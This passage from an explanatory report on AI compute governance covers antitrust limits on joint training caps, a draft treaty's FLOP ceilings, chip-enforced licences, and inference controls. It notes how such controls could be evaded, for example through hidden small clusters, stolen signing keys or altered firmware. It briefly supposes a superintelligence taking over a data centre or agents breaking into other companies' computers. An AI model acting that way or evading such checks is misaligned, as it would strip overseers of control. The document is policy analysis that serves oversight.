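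The plan is easier to adopt than Amodei's and would give a future regulator much better information. Its weakness is that a report on an internal model arrives after the model has shown the worrying ability. If that ability appeared suddenly, the government would know about the danger but have no power to stop the run.

### Antitrust limits on joint caps

AI companies could limit training without a law, but US antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to do this together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose three AI companies agree not to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before July. Each gives up the chance to offer customers a better model sooner, knowing that the others will do the same. A court could see that as an agreement to restrict output, much like an agreement among steelmakers to produce less steel.

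The outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Some agreements, including "naked" restrictions whose only purpose is to limit production, are illegal per se, meaning the court doesn't consider their benefits. For others, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that is illegal per se.

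The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. AI companies could argue that an agreement among themselves concerns a public hazard rather than their fees, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

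Antitrust risk depends on how companies cooperate. A company can delay its own training without an agreement with a competitor, as Anthropic did, and it can let outside evaluators in. Companies can also fund safety research together while each sets its own schedule. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that stronger coordination, which might include limits on training compute, would need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust rules.

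The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some antitrust protection, including review under the more lenient rule of reason. Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial for agreements to slow development. A shared cap on training is hard to describe as joint research, so companies would probably want Congress to pass an explicit exemption before they agreed to a cap.

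## Caps set by treaty and licences checked by the chip

A country that limits its own AI companies may only give others time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Several researchers have therefore proposed compute caps that would bind all the major states. Others have designed chips that stop working when their licence expires, so that enforcing a cap would not depend on trusting the cluster's owner.

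### A ceiling with two bands beneath it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, believe AI companies are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would need none. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the ban on further training would start at 10²³ FLOP.

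By the formulas given earlier, 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 GPU-hours on H100s and is enough to train a model of about 9 billion parameters from scratch. Reaching the ceiling takes about 700,000 GPU-hours and would train a model of about 91 billion parameters.

Before a run in the middle band, the developer's government would give an international technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the training site would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for saved versions of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. The developer could change the procedure mid-run only in small ways agreed beforehand.

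This compute authorization is much more thorough than any required by the laws described above, because reviewers from outside the company see the plan before training starts and either one can refuse it. The treaty would also set a staged cap with a very long first stage. Tests on models from the middle band would inform changes to the limits, but the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of demonstrated success, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

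A separate rule would require any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently in a fast, low-precision format would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the slower rate used earlier, they would take 18 days and five years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore enter the middle band but would struggle to reach the ceiling.

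The treaty focuses on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement now looks weaker, because METR's researchers attribute much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

### A cap on speed and a cap that moves

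*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised March 2025) proposes one compute cap for training and another for inference. Training a model could use no more than 10²⁷ FLOP, including the compute used for earlier models and generated data that contributed to it. The model could run at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre intends the training cap to keep AI from becoming too powerful and the inference cap to keep it from working too fast. Developers would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in inference.

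The speed cap is very high. It equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Suppose 1,000 agents work together, each generating 100 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion parameters. By the inference formula, they use:

1,000 × 100 × 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

That is 1/5,000 of the cap and 1/50 of the reporting threshold. The cap might slow a superintelligence that had taken over a large data centre, but it would do nothing to stop a group of agents breaking into another company's computers. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is a blunt measure and would add safety requirements based on how autonomous, general and capable a system is. A developer would need approval for its safety plan before training a system that is strong in all three.

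David A. Dalrymple's proposed rules, listed in Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance*, set two compute thresholds. State or international inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower threshold while it happens. They would test the model at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute reserved for the tests, and could pause training if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, though the developer could appeal. Runs above the higher threshold would be forbidden unless a large majority of an expert board accepted the safety case and every state's representative agreed.

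Both of Dalrymple's lines would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. At an illustrative rate of 0.1% a day, they would rise 44% in a year. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, the schedule doesn't depend on what anyone has learned. The inspectors could still stop individual runs, and the board could quickly lower the lines if researchers found more efficient training methods.

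Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a board could give new models the same broad set of tests and lower the cap when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. If a model trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP matched the score of one that had needed 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the board could cut the cap by 60%. The tests would only have to track general progress, which is easier than finding every dangerous ability.

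### The largest runs against these limits

The table applies the draft treaty and Aguirre's training rules to runs discussed earlier. The last row is an imaginary run on roughly the scale of OpenAI's Astra.

| Run | Training FLOP | Draft treaty | Aguirre's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on hacking | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | Free | Free, unless the original model is above the reporting line |
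| 1,000 H100-hours of pre-training | 1.4 × 10²¹ | Free | Free |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Free |
| Largest Llama 3 model (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Must report |
| 100,000 H100s for 100 days | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | Banned | Must report |

The hypothetical run would need approval under the draft treaty after four minutes and would pass the treaty's ceiling after seven hours. It would take nearly ten months to reach Aguirre's cap, or about half that on chips twice as fast. Aguirre's cap was higher than the compute used to train any model by March 2025, so it would have stopped only future growth. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ceiling below the compute used for the leading models of 2025, 50 to 100 of which had already passed it. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they already had.

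The hacking experiment would also escape the draft treaty's hardware rule, because it needs far fewer than 16 H100s.

### How a chip would check a licence

A cluster's owner can change the scheduler's settings, and so can get around a treaty cap that is enforced only there. A chip licence is checked inside the processor instead. This idea, known as offline licensing, comes from reports published in January 2024 by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND and by Onni Aarne and colleagues. Petrie (2024) turned it into a simple design for the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs before anything else, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

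The owner sends the authority the ID numbers of its chips and, if the authority asks, the purpose of the work. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each chip. The licence is a small file that contains the chip's ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces the chip's work.

When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine and recent. It then checks the licence's signature with the authority's public key, and checks that the licence is for this chip and that its number has not been used before. If every check passes, the chip permanently records the number, adds the licence's cycles to its allowance and runs normally. The allowance counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

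This licence also binds the cluster's owner, unlike Slurm's signed job credential. The chip needs no internet connection because someone can deliver the licence file by hand.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely matches how long the chip has been in use. A licence therefore limits GPU-hours rather than FLOP.

### A monthly quota for 512 chips

Suppose a laboratory has 512 H100s, and an authority approves 100,000 GPU-hours for a pre-training project in March. Divided equally, that is 195 hours per chip. If each chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence is for:

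195 × 3,600 × 1.7 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles

The authority signs 512 licences. If the laboratory runs all its chips without a break from 1 March, they halt early on 9 March, after about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is the third stage of the earlier staged-cap example. The authority can refuse to sign more licences until a reviewer has seen the results, and the laboratory cannot resume on those chips by resubmitting the job.

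Each licence is tied to a chip rather than to the project, which makes licences awkward for ordinary cluster work. To spread the quota evenly over March, the laboratory would have to run about 134 chips at a time and switch to fresh ones as the licences ran out. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses its remaining allowance if it loses power. If a server with eight chips failed after 72 hours, the laboratory would lose nearly 1,000 GPU-hours.

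The authority could issue ten smaller licences per chip a month, which would limit the same failure to 156 GPU-hours. But each licence uses up permanent memory on the chip, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. At one bit per licence, a chip with 100 spare bits would run out after ten months.

The length of a licence also determines how quickly the authority can stop a run. If a reviewer finds a serious problem when 100,000 chips each have a week left, the run can still use another 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if the authority withholds the next licences. By comparison, OpenAI's Control Room can stop model output in 35 seconds. Owners might save up unused licences, so Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before the authority issues more.

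Alternatively, the chip could request permission every time it starts, including a random number in each request so that nobody could reuse an old reply. This needs no permanent record of past licences and would allow short-term licences, but an outage at the authority could stop every chip that needed a renewal.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a less strict version, in which a chip without a licence may keep running at reduced capacity. This would make an outage less disruptive, but it would also let a banned run continue slowly, with a chip at 10% of normal speed doing three days' work in a month.

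### Requiring several signatures

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can make valid licences for any chip. Petrie therefore suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or that a chip accept signatures from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The regulators could belong to different countries, so none could license chips alone.

The choice of rule affects more than theft. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given regulator's key in a year, and each regulator is out of action 5% of the time. If these events are independent, the results are:

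| Signatures required | Chance of forged licences in a year | Share of time when nobody can get a licence | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.000001% | 23% | 1 |

Requiring three signatures out of five protects well against both theft and outages. It also prevents any government from shutting down a rival's chips or keeping its own companies licensed on its own. The risks would not really be independent, though. If all five regulators bought the same signing software, one flaw could expose every key.

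The key that the chip manufacturer uses to sign firmware is another weak point, because the firmware contains the rules for checking licences. A thief with that key could load firmware that ignores licences, without stealing anything from the regulators. Firmware signing would therefore need similar protection, perhaps with its own set of independent signatories.

Requiring several signatures also makes it harder for an issuer to abuse its power. A single government could refuse licences to a university that criticised it, or delay them for a foreign company that competed with a domestic one. Petrie thinks chip manufacturers shouldn't decide either, because they might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. But a group of signatories could still agree to treat someone unfairly, so applicants would need published rules and a way to appeal.

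Scher and colleagues consider using such licences to keep countries in a treaty. Each new chip would need continuing approval from several countries, and if one country withdrew, the others could stop renewing the licences on its chips. They also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They left both out of the main draft and chose milder deterrents. The threat might discourage withdrawal, but it would also give each side a way to damage the other's economy in an unrelated dispute, and few governments would accept that risk.

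### What exists by late 2026

Many of the parts needed for chip-checked licences already exist. NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 describes checks that reject altered or outdated firmware. Petrie infers from this that the chip also has the secure memory a licence would need, though perhaps little of it is free. Phones routinely stop working after their owners report them stolen. Aguirre notes that IBM and Intel sell processors with features they can unlock after delivery.

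In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a basic firmware version of on-chip licensing in three months and a sturdier one in six, and deploy it within a year. A more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years. Another estimate, from early 2024, put secure on-chip controls two to five years away. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate and thought the work would still take that long. Al Ramiah and colleagues also say that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready for use. None of these authors reports a working system in which a public authority licenses AI chips.

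A more ambitious design would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that could enforce rules on the chip's behaviour. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they are sure that nobody could credibly evade them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the enclosure would detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys, and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The devices could also exchange signed messages to verify claims about a job running on thousands of chips.

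With those messages, a sealed system could in principle limit the total FLOP of one training run, which Petrie's separate countdowns cannot do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers several ways to modify chips, from software and firmware changes to retrofitted hardware and new designs with the protection built in. It describes plans for a system and does not report results from a working one.

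Export policy may produce a simpler control first. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These might include regular location checks with a server. A chip's location can be hard to fake because no signal travels faster than light. If a signed reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. These checks would help find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't show how much compute a chip has used or what it was used for.

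### How ready controls on inference are

Licences that count cycles would limit inference as well as training, but they couldn't distinguish a harmless request from a dangerous one. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms for governing inference by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. They range from checks on a model's written reasoning to restrictions on what the model may do.

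Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-level scale by how ready its technology is. At the top level, a major provider already uses the technology in a commercial product. At the second, the technology exists but needs two or three more years of work. At the third, it needs five to ten years of research, and at the fourth, it is only an academic idea. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are at the top level.

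The scale measures only whether the technology exists. Ansari separately examines whether it would withstand someone trying to defeat it, considering attackers with three levels of capability and four roles, such as the company that runs the model or the person using it. The mechanisms work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Further training can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform may survive.

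This is a serious limitation for a treaty, because the governments bound by it could defeat these controls. OpenAI's Control Room, by contrast, can stop an OpenAI researcher's job, but it doesn't protect anyone who distrusts OpenAI, because OpenAI runs it.

The ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports agreement scores of 0.74 (weighted) and 0.53 (unweighted), where 1 is perfect agreement, but warns against relying too much on such a small sample.

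Ansari also explains why a cap on training alone may not be enough. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it can reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. A developer could then stay under the draft treaty's ceiling and still run a system as capable as a much larger model.

### Who would hold the power

Treaty caps would give inspectors and officials considerable power. They would see training data, track chips and monitor researchers. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto any run in the middle band anywhere in the world. A university in Brazil or Kenya could have an approved experiment refused for reasons unrelated to safety. Aguirre acknowledges that, within each country, limiting compute looks much like nationalising it.

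Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative concentrates power more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They note that democracies already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports, and they suggest narrow legal powers and checks by several countries. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is expected soon. Otherwise, the treaty would definitely concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that might never occur. In either case, it would matter how officials are chosen and whether people can appeal, and the draft covers appeals by individual researchers in much less detail than disputes between states.

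### Whether anyone could verify it

The case for verification rests on how few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Intelligence services can also find the largest data centres, and probably those with as few as 10,000 H100s, from their size and electricity use.

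Clusters below that size are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 H100s could be found and expect those under 100 to be quite difficult to find, yet their own limit is 16. They would supplement searches with sales records, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Developers could also spread training over scattered hardware that inspectors would struggle to find.

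Declared facilities are also hard to verify. Inspectors might limit the speed of connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs faster connections than inference does. That distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, which includes inference. If inspectors couldn't establish what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Military and intelligence clusters would get less intrusive checks, which might persuade governments to sign, but those clusters are also the best places to hide violations.

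### What it would cost ordinary research

The training limits alone would affect few university projects. Most could stay below 10²² FLOP and need no approval, and inspectors could presumably approve larger harmless projects. The hardware rule would affect far more people. The university group with 80 H100s mentioned earlier has five times the limit, so its cluster would have to be in a declared facility even if nobody used it for a large run. Scher and colleagues say that owners of small clusters could move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This would be a modest inconvenience for some groups but a serious one for those whose data cannot leave the building.

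The draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, three years from now 16 H100s could do what takes 432 today. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the hardware limit to less than one H100, and eventually monitor home computers. The RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) also describes how, as the cost of reproducing an ability falls, more people and organisations have a reason to acquire it, which widens the gap between demand and the access a regime is willing to allow.

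Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap cannot last unless research into more efficient methods also stops, at least for general-purpose AI. A ban on this research would probably have covered Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla, which showed how to train a better model with the same compute. Many useful experiments on training methods are small, so the ban would depend on people judging what a project is for. They would have to use the same judgement to protect harmless work, such as medical imaging, for which the draft allows exceptions.

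Aguirre's caps would leave almost all university research unaffected, since even the threshold for reporting is about 7 million H100-hours. But Aguirre admits that falling compute requirements could soon make the caps useless. The two ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000 because they reflect different views of how close current models are to being dangerous. If they are already close, only something like the lower ceiling leaves a margin of safety, and researchers would have to accept its limits on their work. If they are still far from dangerous, the higher ceiling would provide extra time while restricting research much less. Nobody can yet test which view is right without training larger models.
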